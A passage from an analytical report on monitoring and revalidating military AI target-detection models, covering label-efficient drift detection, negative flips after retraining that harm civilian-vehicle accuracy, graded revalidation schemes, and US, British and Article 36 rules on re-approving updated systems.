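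The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The result is 91 cases, and the evaluator concludes that accuracy has fallen if the detector got 71 or fewer right.

| Accuracy has fallen from 85% to | Cases needed | Time at 3 confirmed cases a day | Time at 10 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 342 | 114 days | 34 days |
| 75% | 91 | 30 days | 9 days |
| 65% | 25 | 8 days | 3 days |

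If the detector makes 200 identifications a day, a fall from 85% to 75% correct adds 20 errors a day. A unit with three confirmed cases a day would take 30 days to finish the test, by which time the detector would have made 600 additional errors.

The wait may be longer, because twenty similar trucks in one convoy provide little more evidence than one independent case. Measuring the detector separately in clear weather and fog takes 91 cases for each. These cases measure only how often the detector's identifications are right. To measure how many vehicles it misses, patrols have to find vehicles without its help. If one in every 50 places they inspect holds a military vehicle, finding 91 takes about 4,550 inspections.

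A unit can't reasonably wait a month before it reacts, so commanders should decide beforehand how to respond to warning signs. If the images or the detector's confidence scores change markedly, the unit can require a second, independent source for every identification and stop using the detector where an error would do the most harm. It can also reassign analysts and patrols to confirm identifications, since raising confirmations from three a day to ten shortens the test from 30 days to nine.

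These restrictions should stay until the labelled cases justify lifting them. The first 30 cases provide little evidence, though a commander under pressure may want to lift the restrictions then if no fall in performance is apparent. If the detector got 24 of the 30 right, its measured accuracy is 80%, but its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 61% to 92%.

The unit finds fewer targets while restrictions last, and with an oversensitive monitor they might last most of the year. Even so, when the detector supports strikes near civilians, it seems right to restrict its use first and check afterwards whether performance has fallen. If the detector only sorts images for analysts who will look at all of them anyway, the unit could continue as usual until the results are in.

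### Getting more out of few labels

A random sample is a wasteful way to look for errors if the model is usually right. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, 2026) first divide the cases into groups, for example by predicted class and brightness, and give each group its proportional share of the labels. Within each group, they sample more heavily from cases where the model seems uncertain, then weight the results to correct for this, so a case five times as likely to be chosen counts one fifth as much.

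On a standard set of handwritten digits, where the model made 1% errors, 100 labels chosen this way were as useful as about 900 random ones. On everyday photographs, where it made 19% errors, they were only as useful as about 160. The error rates in the worked example are closer to 19%, and a similar gain there would reduce the 91 cases to about 57. On another dataset, choosing uncertain cases without the groups did slightly worse than random sampling.

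The weighting is valid only if every case has some chance of being chosen. Feedback from strikes does not meet this condition, because an object the detector missed cannot be chosen. The method also becomes less precise when a model is confidently wrong, because sampling then favors the wrong cases, and a single error among the rarely chosen ones carries a large weight.

Another approach is to have a second model label the rest. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger model to guess the right answers for many unlabelled images and calculates the deployed model's error rate from those guesses. It then checks the guesses against the truth on a few labelled images and corrects the estimate for any bias. If the guesses give an error rate of 12%, but understate the true rate by four points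 on the labelled images, the corrected estimate is 16%.

In their main experiment, the researchers added increasing noise to a stream of images, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The error rate passed the permitted limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, a method that used only the labelled images raised one at about step 800, and a method that used no labels never raised one. The combined method therefore needed about 160 labels after the limit was passed, compared with about 200 for the method that used only labelled images. At three confirmed cases a day, that is 53 days instead of 67. The researchers had accepted a fairly high 25% chance of a false alarm.

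The method also tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, which could be dangerous in a long war. If a model's error rate is 15% for 300 days and then jumps to 25%, the average takes another 300 days to reach a limit of 20%. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for persistent declines. To catch sudden ones, a unit would have to restart the average regularly and allow for the extra false alarms. The labelled images must also be a random sample of what the model receives, so the method cannot correct for selective feedback either.

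### Testing whether a decision is still adequate

A commander may not need the exact error rate if knowing it would not change a decision. If a unit already checks every identification against two other sources, a fall in accuracy from 85% to 75% may not change how it should work. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, present RADAR, a method that tests whether an earlier decision is still close to the best one available. It infers from the original decision how the planner weighed competing goals, such as speed and workload. It then uses half the recent data to find the best decision for present conditions, and the other half to measure how much worse the old one performs. If the gap exceeds a set tolerance, RADAR raises an alarm.

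In one experiment, a shop had to divide its shelf space between clothing, footwear and accessories, with pictures of items representing customer demand. When the pictures changed but the best division stayed the same, an ordinary test for changed data raised an alarm in all 50 runs, while RADAR did so in 6% of them. When the best division changed but the shop's costs barely moved, RADAR raised an alarm in 68% of runs, compared with 4% for a test that tracked costs. When the change was a third as strong, RADAR raised an alarm in only 14% of runs.

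Zheng and colleagues also applied RADAR to old records from Atlanta, whose police kept the same patrol zones from 2011 to 2019. An ordinary test raised an alarm at every check, which would have been useless to a planner. RADAR first raised an alarm in June 2016. New zones introduced in 2019 reduced the imbalance in workload by 43%, so a better plan existed by then, but this does not confirm that 2016 was the right time to raise an alarm.

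An army could try the same idea on the areas it assigns to surveillance drones, but it would need a formula for what the plan is meant to achieve and reliable data on present conditions. If the data are the detector's own counts, a district where the enemy has hidden its vehicles will look empty, and a plan that leaves out that district may pass the test. Zheng and colleagues also warn that the absence of an alarm is inconclusive, because there may be too little data.

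### Why enemy adaptation is harder to detect than weather

Fog can be forecast, affects a whole area and returns every year, so an army can collect foggy images and learn what to expect. Opponents, whom Moore describes as constantly changing their appearance and technology, will prefer changes that make the detector fail. Once one opposing unit finds a change that works, others can copy it within days, while labelling 91 cases may take a month.

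Successful concealment is also the change that monitoring is least likely to detect. A well-hidden vehicle looks like a hedge or an empty field, so the images may resemble the reference sample more closely than before. The detector reports nothing, so there is no confidence score to monitor, and because nobody strikes or inspects the site, there is no label to show that the detector missed the vehicle.

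An average over all vehicles can also hide a drop in performance on one type. Suppose an opponent finds a way to conceal a type of launcher that makes up 5% of its vehicles, and the detector goes from recognising 90% of those launchers to recognising 10%. Overall accuracy falls only from 85% to 81%, and detecting that change takes more than 500 labelled vehicles. Checking the launchers separately takes only five labelled launchers. A detector that still recognised 90% of launchers would have less than a 1% chance of recognising two or fewer of the five, while one that recognised 10% would have a 99% chance. Evaluators should therefore keep separate results for the types that matter most, even if each has only a handful of cases.

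The difficulty is finding five hidden launchers without the detector. Ground patrols, radar, intercepted signals and abandoned enemy positions can reveal some. A unit can then check its earlier images of those places to see whether the detector marked anything. It can also hide its own vehicles under captured nets and fly the detector over them. This tests the detector only against concealment methods the unit already knows, but it provides ground truth within a day.

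If an opponent learns that a unit restricts its detector when monitoring flags unusual images, it has a reason to make images look unusual. The unit loses some time to this trick if it restricts the detector at a warning and then uses labelled cases to check whether performance has fallen. If it abandons the detector at every warning, it could lose the detector for the whole campaign.

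## Updating a model without losing what it did well

When a detector has become less accurate, developers usually retrain it on recent images. Retraining can change any of the model's answers, including ones that were right before. A careful update therefore takes six steps:

1. Confirm why performance fell.
2. Collect and label new data.
3. Retrain the model.
4. Compare the old and new versions on the same cases.
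5. Release the new version to a few units.
6. Keep the old version ready in case the new one fails.

Developers who retrain a model before finding the cause of its errors may miss a fogged lens or an outdated target record, the database entry that says what a site is and whether it is a military objective. In Ukraine in 2022, the problem was the source of the images. A volunteer team called Avengers, which later joined the defence ministry, had trained models to track Russian columns using footage from fixed roadside cameras. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that these models became less useful when Russian forces left the north and stopped moving freely along the roads. More roadside footage would not have helped, so the team had to switch to drone video, which has different angles, resolutions and object sizes.

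The simplest mistake in retraining is to use only the new images. If these show repainted trucks but no ambulances, the loss function no longer penalises errors about ambulances, and the model may stop recognising them. Mixing the old images back in reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### Learning from its own labels

Labelling is slow, so developers often have the current model draw bounding boxes and ask people to correct them. The Avengers team also built models to help its analysts with annotation. This risks a feedback loop in which a model's mistakes become training labels for the next model.

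A batch of images might show 500 vehicles in the open and 500 under nets. The current model finds 450 of those in the open and 150 of those under nets. If labellers correct the boxes the model drew but do not search for vehicles it missed, 350 netted vehicles enter the training set as empty ground, and the next model is penalised for finding them. A test set labelled the same way would hide the damage, because it would include only 600 of the 1,000 vehicles. A model that found those 600 and missed the other 400 would have a measured recall of 100%.

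Developers can break the loop by having people label a random share of the images without seeing the model's boxes, and by marking machine-suggested labels in the provenance record. According to CSIS, Avengers keeps a separate validation set that shares no content with its training data and includes tanks in unusual colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. This set protects against the loop if people labelled its images without the model's help.

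### Comparing both versions on the same cases

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a "negative flip" as a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The new model's accuracy equals the old model's, plus the share of positive flips, minus the share of negative flips. An update can therefore raise accuracy and still introduce many new errors.

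The table shows an imaginary update, tested on 900 military and 100 civilian vehicles.

| | Old accuracy | Negative flips | Positive flips | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military (900) | 80% | 36 | 90 | 86% |
| Civilian (100) | 80% | 20 | 6 | 66% |
| All (1,000) | 80% | 56 | 96 | 84% |

Overall accuracy has risen by four points, but the updated model now misidentifies 34 of the 100 civilian vehicles in the test set, up from 20. Overall accuracy still rose because nine in ten test vehicles were military, and accuracy on those improved by six points. If b is the military share of vehicles, overall accuracy changes by 6b − 14(1 − b) points, which is positive only when b is above 70%. In a district where one vehicle in ten is military, the update would lower overall accuracy from 80% to 68%.

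Even with the test's own mix of vehicles, whether the update is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The update corrects a net 54 errors on military vehicles but adds a net 14 on civilian ones, so it does more harm than good if an error about a civilian vehicle is more than about four times as harmful as one about a military vehicle. A developer who chooses the model with the higher overall accuracy treats the two errors as equally harmful, probably without meaning to.

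That weighting is a decision about acceptable harm, so the commander responsible for the system should make it, not the training software. The model's performance on a protected class should not get worse unless a named person explicitly decides to allow it. The protected classes should include civilian and medical vehicles and the army's own troops. A developer of remotely controlled machine guns said in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that AI might fail to tell Ukrainian soldiers from Russian ones, since they may wear the same uniform.

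The rule calls for a decision rather than automatic rejection because scores also fall by chance. If 12 answers flip in each of five protected classes, two equally good models will show a drop in at least one class about nine times in ten. The civilian result in the table is harder to attribute to chance, because equally good models would split 26 flips that badly against the new version only about once in 200 comparisons. When a drop is too small to interpret, the commander can ask for more test vehicles of that class.

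Retraining on more data does not prevent negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found a high rate of negative flips after fine-tuning a model on old and new data together. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) cites earlier work that found many negative flips between two models that differed only in the random numbers from which training began. Developers can reduce the flips by giving more weight in training to examples the old model got right, or by blending the old and new parameters. But a model that stays close to the old one may also keep its errors, and neither method specifically protects civilians unless the developer adds that protection.

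Flips also matter to operators, who learn where a model tends to fail and check it there. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* describes research in which an update made a model more accurate, but answers incompatible with the old model's severely hurt users' trust and overall performance. One measure of compatibility is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one keeps. In the example, it is 95% for military vehicles and 75% for civilian ones, so an operator who had learned to trust the model about buses would now be wrong to do so.

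An update can make a model less robust as well as less accurate. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates after which a model still classifies an ordinary image correctly but misclassifies a deliberately altered version that the old model classified correctly. Testers therefore have to repeat their deception tests as well as their accuracy tests after an update.

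### Ukraine's contest with camouflage

In June 2026, RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reported that Russian forces had begun painting zebra stripes on trucks to confuse Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told the broadcaster that a person can easily see through the disguise, but that a classifier would need retraining on thousands of images of striped vehicles. The Russians could then change the paint, and the classifier would need retraining again. A truck with a swirling pattern had already appeared by the time of the report.

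Ukraine was attacking these trucks on roads that civilians also use. Green paint and the Russian "Z" symbol are among the cues that separate a military truck from a civilian one of the same make. Teaching a model to ignore colours and markings might be the quickest remedy for new paint, but it would also remove those cues. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy warned that a model trained on military buses should not generalise to school buses. A hurried update to defeat the stripes could easily produce the result in the table.

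Ukrainian developers work fast. CSIS reports that the team behind Zvook, a network of microphones that detects aircraft by sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone, and then upgrades the software on all its stations remotely. Kreps (2025) writes in *AI on the Frontline* that developers of Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system, deployed changes to the live system within days while units were fighting. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, which draws on interviews with 38 Ukrainian and Australian soldiers, officials and specialists, describes innovation cycles that last weeks.

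Much of the training data comes from Delta. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million labelled frames and is still adding more. Labellers follow written standards for resolution, season and metadata. A drone maker can request footage that matches its own camera and flying height, which should bring the training data closer to what the drone records in use.

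Ukraine also shares the data with allies. In August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner to agree access, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology*. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which summarises a New York Times report, reports that about 30 Ukrainian companies use the platform and up to 12 British ones are expected to join. The companies train their models inside a closed computing environment and cannot download the raw footage. This keeps the data from Russia, but an ally's evaluators would have to check the labels inside the platform, under Ukraine's conditions. A labelling error in the shared collection could also affect dozens of products.

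### What is known about results

The Ukrainian ministry reports that its detection system finds 70% of enemy targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The ministry gives no false-alarm rate and doesn't break down the 70% by target class or weather. Digital State, a Ukrainian government website, had already published the same 70% figure by the end of 2025. Frequent retraining may have kept performance steady while the Russians changed their camouflage, or the ministry may have repeated an old figure.

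The 70% seems to conflict with an estimate from Ihor Matviyuk, a drone maker whose company leaves the final strike to an operator. He told Military Times that software detects fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. Both figures could be right if they are shares of different totals. Suppose an area holds 100 vehicles, analysts can find 60 of them in the video, and the software detects 42 of those 60. It has found 70% of the known vehicles but only 42% of all the vehicles. A ministry that counts misses by comparing the software's detections with its analysts' cannot count vehicles that both overlooked.

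Strike figures are also hard to interpret. CSIS, relying on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, reports that drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets about 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for those without it. A person still chose the target, so the gain is mostly evidence about how well the drones steer through jamming. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* likewise found in 2025 that drones with machine vision could follow a target but relied on people to tell targets apart.

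In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, according to the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. That figure doesn't show the success rate, which would have halved if attempts had risen twentyfold. Molloy recommends statistical field studies and standard reporting to reduce bias in decisions about drones. For model updates, the most useful study would run successive versions on the same footage and publish the predictions that flipped in each class.

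### The case for speed and the case against it

The best argument for fast updates is that the old model's errors also kill the wrong people. While an army tests the replacement, units either keep using a model that no longer recognises what is in front of it or do without one. If the enemy repaints its trucks every four weeks and testing takes 30 days, every new model will be out of date by the time it is approved.

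An unvetted model may fail in ways that nobody has learned to expect, and in every unit on the same day. CSIS notes that Ukraine keeps many radars switched off until Zvook's microphones detect something, to avoid attracting attacks. If a Zvook update stopped the stations from detecting one type of drone, nobody would have a reason to turn on the radar that could have found it.

A hypothetical detector that makes 200 identifications a day allows a rough comparison of the risks. After a change in camouflage, the old version gets 50 wrong each day, a good update would get 30 wrong, and a faulty one 90. Full revalidation takes 30 days and catches every fault, while a short check takes five days and catches none.

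| | Good update | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Released to all units after 5 days, fault noticed 25 days later | 500 errors avoided | 1,000 errors added |
| Released to all units after 5 days, fault noticed 5 days later | 500 errors avoided | 200 errors added |
| Tried in a tenth of units for 5 days, then released to all | 410 errors avoided | 20 errors added |

If nobody notices a fault for 25 days, early release does less harm on average only when fewer than one update in three is faulty. If a tenth of the units try the update first, early release is better unless nearly all updates are faulty. Those units would need about 32 confirmed cases to detect a fault this large, which would take three to four days at ten cases a day. Smaller faults would take longer to detect. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious, but an update that avoids 410 errors about trucks could still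 be unacceptable if it adds 20 about ambulances.

The trial works only if units can return to the old version quickly. They need a stored copy that runs on the current hardware, and its confidence threshold, because 80% confidence in one version may not mean the same as 80% in the next. They also need to know which version each drone has. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *How Software Modifications Affects Drone Warfare* counts at least 25 builds of Russian drone software, about four of which received regular updates in 2025. With that many in use, a report that a drone misidentified a truck is of little help to a developer unless it names the software version. Kreps recommends attaching the model version, the threshold, the time and the supporting evidence to every AI-assisted recommendation.

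Trial units can also run both versions on the same video while operators act on the output of only one. Where the versions agree on "military" or "civilian", they are both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements affect which one is more accurate. In the earlier example, reviewers would have to confirm what 152 vehicles really were instead of 1,000. At ten a day, that takes about 15 days instead of 100.

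### Graded revalidation

Under graded revalidation, the amount of testing depends on what the update could change and how much harm an error would do. The table shows one possible scheme, which would apply in addition to any legal duty to review the system again.

| Change | Testing before use | First use |
|---|---|---|
| Repair that should not affect identifications | Replay stored cases and confirm that every answer is identical | All units |
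| New threshold, or retraining for new paint on a known vehicle | Stored cases scored by class, images of the new paint, calibration, deception tests | A few units, with a second source for every identification |
| New target class, sensor or region | New field tests in those conditions and an exercise with operators | A few units, after the tests |
| Less human control over the choice of target | Full revalidation | None until it is complete |

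A new threshold belongs in the second row because it can change as many identifications as retraining does. The size of a software change is a poor guide to its effects, since even training from a different random start produces negative flips.

The scheme needs a safeguard against gradual decline. If each update is allowed to lower accuracy on ambulances by one point, ten updates can lower it by ten, even though each passed its comparison with the previous version. Testers should compare each update with both the previous version and the last version that passed full revalidation, and repeat the full tests at fixed intervals. They also have to keep adding new cases to the stored set.

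Armies may disagree about which systems deserve the lighter grades. Molloy argues that small, expendable drones should not carry the same regulatory burden as crewed aircraft. That is reasonable for airworthiness, because nobody is on board and the drone costs little to replace. But these are poor reasons to relax tests of target identification, because a cheap drone can hit a school bus as easily as an expensive one can.

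After every update, a developer could run a quick test based on Ukraine's trials in September. Each drone in those trials had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. But a model that locked on to any moving vehicle would pass, so the test also needs civilian vehicles that the drone must ignore.

Graded revalidation seems the best available option for a force at war, as long as testing covers the protected classes whenever an update could change an identification. A month's delay does little harm to an army at peace, so full revalidation is easier to justify there.

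### When the supplier controls the changes

All of this assumes that the army decides when its model changes. That may not be true of a commercial language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, which Military Times reported was part of the Maven Smart System. If a supplier runs a model on its own computers, it can replace the model, adjust its safety rules or retire it without changing any of the customer's files. A copy on the military's own network is easier to control, provided the supplier cannot update it remotely.

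Buyers can ask for a fixed version, notice of every change, time to test the replacement and access to the old version until testing ends. Suppliers have some good reasons to resist. They may need to close a security hole within hours, and supporting many old versions is expensive. A contract could allow emergency repairs but require the supplier to disclose them at once, so that units can restrict the model until somebody has replayed the stored cases.

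An army can also check for unannounced changes itself by running the same private set of images through the model every day. For a 99% chance of noticing an update, the set needs 28 images if the update alters 15% of answers and about 920 if it alters only 0.5%. This method works well for detectors that always give the same answer to the same image. With a language model, testers have to ask each question many times and look for a change in how often the answer is right.

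Secrecy makes it harder to examine the changes a supplier makes to its software. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies encrypt the software in their drone modules so that Russia cannot copy it from captured ones. Unless the company shares the key, the army that bought the module cannot inspect the software either. It can hash the encrypted file to see whether it has changed, but it has to test the drone to find out what the change does.

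Armies have least control over commercial tools that soldiers adopt on their own. Kreps warns that commanders may not know which of these tools are shaping their plans, and that the tools will not record the model version behind a recommendation. She advises commanders to provide approved alternatives and have units report any unapproved tools still in use. If an approved model changes without notice, the army should suspend approval for any task that affects the choice of targets until it has repeated its tests. If the supplier will not disclose changes, the army should not use the model for such tasks, because the earlier test results apply to a version that may no longer exist.

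## Rules on approval, testing and re-approval

When an American force retrains a targeting model, whether it has to repeat its tests depends mainly on whether the software counts as part of a weapon. The rules are strictest for weapons that choose and attack targets themselves, and looser for software that advises a person, even if that person then orders a strike on a target the software marked.

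### The American directive on autonomy in weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including those on remotely operated platforms. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected. Both must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the directive does not define "appropriate".

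Developers must show in realistic tests that the weapon works against an opponent who is trying to defeat it. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request the operator's input. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, with a legal review each time. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

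Semi-autonomous weapons have to pass the tests but do not need the senior review. The same is true of some supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks. The Patriot seems to be one of these exempt systems, although its automatic mode contributed to the death of a US Navy pilot in 2003.

Under the directive, any change to a system after initial operational testing requires tests to confirm that its critical safety features still work. Senior officials must review the system again if its algorithms, mission, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those previously approved. The directive also provides for monitoring to identify when a change in the design or the environment calls for more testing, so a move from desert to jungle could trigger new tests even if the software has not changed.

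The directive is weaker on data provenance. It requires data sources to be open to audit by "relevant personnel", which implies some kind of record, but it does not list what the record must contain. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. This criticism is fair if it means that the directive sets no maximum error rate and does not require testers to hold back whole sites or score civilian vehicles separately. But AI in a weapon still has to pass the general tests.

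### Why decision support falls outside

The directive covers only weapon systems. A program that helps a missile's operator find targets may be covered as part of the missile, but a separate platform such as Maven, whose output a person reads before ordering a strike, appears not to be. A Pentagon official likewise states that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

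CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software linking detection to attack should count as a weapon system in its own right. The case for this is strong where people approve targets faster than they can check them, because the software then largely determines what gets hit. But the definition needs a limit, because weather forecasts and maps also affect what gets hit. If every such tool needed approval from three senior officials, the officials would soon sign without reading. It might be sensible to include only software that names, ranks or locates individual targets.

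The Pentagon may soon have to draw such a boundary anyway. NDTV reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to anticipate "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The document also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. Although it is unclassified, the latest public version dates from 2018.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, but there was still no public sign of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the definitions because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised"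 interchangeably. Extending the testing rules to decision support would be more useful to an evaluator.

The presidential memorandum applies more widely to AI in national security. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), it requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and requires contracts to stop suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. The contract requirement gives the government some protection against a supplier that withdraws a model. It is less clear whether the requirement would cover an update that the supplier considers an improvement but that makes the model worse at recognising ambulances.

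### The test manual and the guidebooks

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), has a broader scope than the directive. It sets procedures for testing "artificial intelligence-enabled and autonomous systems", a description that fits decision support as well as weapons. In an operational test, ordinary military users try a system in realistic conditions, so testers may find problems such as Maven's flickering boxes.

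The manual governs only testing. Testers report what they found, and other officials decide whether to field the system. American law forbids the largest weapon programmes from entering full production until operational testing is complete, but a software platform may never enter "full production" in that sense. An evaluator who receives a test report should therefore check which model version it covers, where the test data came from and what change would require another test.

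Guidebooks rank below the manuals and are not binding. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, says in its briefing slides that manuals set out what is required and guidebooks explain how to do it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier tests that engineers run while building a system.

A newer instruction requires teams to keep records, though for a different purpose. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September 2026, teams that use AI to develop software have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test it. The rule covers AI-written code in a targeting platform, but it does not seem to require a record of the images used to train the platform's detector, although a similar form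 could be used for both.

### New models within 30 days

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy aims to give the armed forces the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. It covers AI across the department, including battle management and decision support. It sets deadlines for deployment but leaves monitoring, data records and re-approval to other rules. It also set up a board to remove bureaucratic barriers, which can waive requirements not set by law. The strategy accepts "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly.

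Thirty days is enough for some useful tests. At ten confirmed cases a day, a team could collect 300, enough to support an upper limit of about 1% on the error rate if the model got all of them right. The team would still not know how the model performs in untested conditions, or how officers' habits will change after a few months of using it. This much testing may be enough for a model that summarises documents people read anyway. A model that ranks targets needs more, so the department could meet the deadline for summarising documents but miss it for ranking targets.

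A memo on counter-drone weapons applies the same policy. According to the official release, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay as an operational risk and reuse earlier approvals and test data for comparable decisions. They should generally complete legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. If an official has not acted after 30 days, the applicant notifies the defense secretary's office. The memo seems to be the same guidance that Vincent (2026) reports on in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reissued in a corrected copy in November.

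Some of these rules are good practice. Officials may grant conditional or time-limited approvals where tests support a low or manageable risk, which is better than a choice between full approval and none. Reusing test data from another site also saves time, but only if someone checks that the two sites are comparable. Results from a desert base may not apply to a base with snow and nearby airline traffic.

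The incentives favor approval, though. An official who refuses a request must write down the reason and send it to a joint task force, but the release mentions no similar duty to explain an approval. If a counter-drone system later hits a friendly aircraft, investigators may find little record of why an official approved the request, even if other officials' objections are fully documented.

### Who is left to apply the rules

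While the Pentagon was speeding up approvals, it cut the staff who could check them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office cut from 94 employees to 46 and ended its contractor support. The office, which wrote Manual 5000.101, oversees tests of every kind of weapon, so only some of the 46 can work on AI.

The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which helps commanders plan operations that harm fewer civilians, shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025, even though Congress had established it in law. Its work matters for AI because someone has to identify the schools and clinics that a targeting system should recognise, and to study what went wrong when a strike hits one.

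The Pentagon argued that the test office duplicated work done elsewhere and that a smaller office would speed up weapons delivery. The services still run their own operational tests, but they also want the weapons they are testing, which is why Congress created a separate office in 1983.

That independence could weaken further. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a plan to create a military command for autonomous systems by October 2027, with a purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. Putting users and testers in the same command would speed up repairs, but the command would also be judging systems it had chosen to buy.

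Use of Maven has grown, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a programme of record, which gives it a settled place in the budget and makes it harder to cancel. Programmes of record usually face more formal oversight than experiments. The designation is not evidence that Maven passed any particular test, and a supplier should not present it as such.

### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's main rulebook is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout defence, from an analyst's ranking tool to an armed drone. Each major part of the ministry appoints a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams assess ethical and safety risks and refer the most serious ones upwards, ultimately to ministers.

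The British requirements cover a system from the choice of training data through testing and monitoring in service to retirement. An evaluator can therefore ask a British team for a data record and a monitoring plan without first proving that its software is a weapon. The American directive has more specific triggers for renewed approval, but they apply to fewer systems.

JSP 936 is internal policy rather than legislation, so the ministry can change it without a vote in Parliament, and someone harmed by a strike could not enforce it directly in court. The public can read the rules but not the assessments that teams write under them, so it is hard to tell whether the broader British scope has produced better decisions.

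### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the main international duty to review weapons. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the treaty. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and reviews its weapons under its own policy.

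The reviewer considers how the state intends to use the weapon and whether its expected effects would comply with the law. Some rules, such as those against blinding lasers, ban a weapon outright, while others depend on how the weapon performs. A weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military target is indiscriminate, so a lawyer reviewing an autonomous drone needs to know how often it mistakes buses for armoured vehicles, and in what conditions. The lawyer cannot answer the legal question from an overall accuracy figure, such as 94%, alone.

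There is disagreement over whether Article 36 covers decision-support software. On a narrow reading, a program that only displays information is not a weapon. But the treaty also covers a new "means or method of warfare", and an army that begins to choose its targets from a machine's ranked list has arguably adopted a new method. This broader reading seems better for software such as Lavender, which rated people as possible targets. If a state is unsure whether the article applies, doing the review anyway has little downside.

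Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews or submit them to anyone. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, told diplomats in March that weapons reviews were already a legal obligation. It wanted the other measures under discussion, including testing, to become legal rules too.

### When an update makes a weapon new

Article 36 refers to a "new" weapon but does not define "new". The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews includes existing weapons that a state modifies. This guidance is harder to apply to AI models than to physical changes such as a larger warhead, because developers can retrain a model every week and each version may produce different outputs.

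The rules that address the problem use different tests.

| Rule | What triggers a new test or review |
|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Any change after operational testing for safety tests, and a substantial change in algorithms, mission, environment, targets or countermeasures for senior review |
| UN draft of December 2025 | A change with a significant impact on how the weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets, or on its expected effects |
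| US counter-drone memo | For a safety review, a material change that creates a new risk |

The UN draft is the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working paper of a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons.

All three rules would allow a developer to correct a spelling mistake on a menu without consulting lawyers, but retraining is harder to classify. The hypothetical update in the previous section improved overall accuracy but reduced accuracy on civilian vehicles, which is a significant impact and a new risk. A reviewer who saw only the overall accuracy would call the update an improvement. Nobody can decide whether a change is "significant" or "material" until someone has tested both versions on each class of object.

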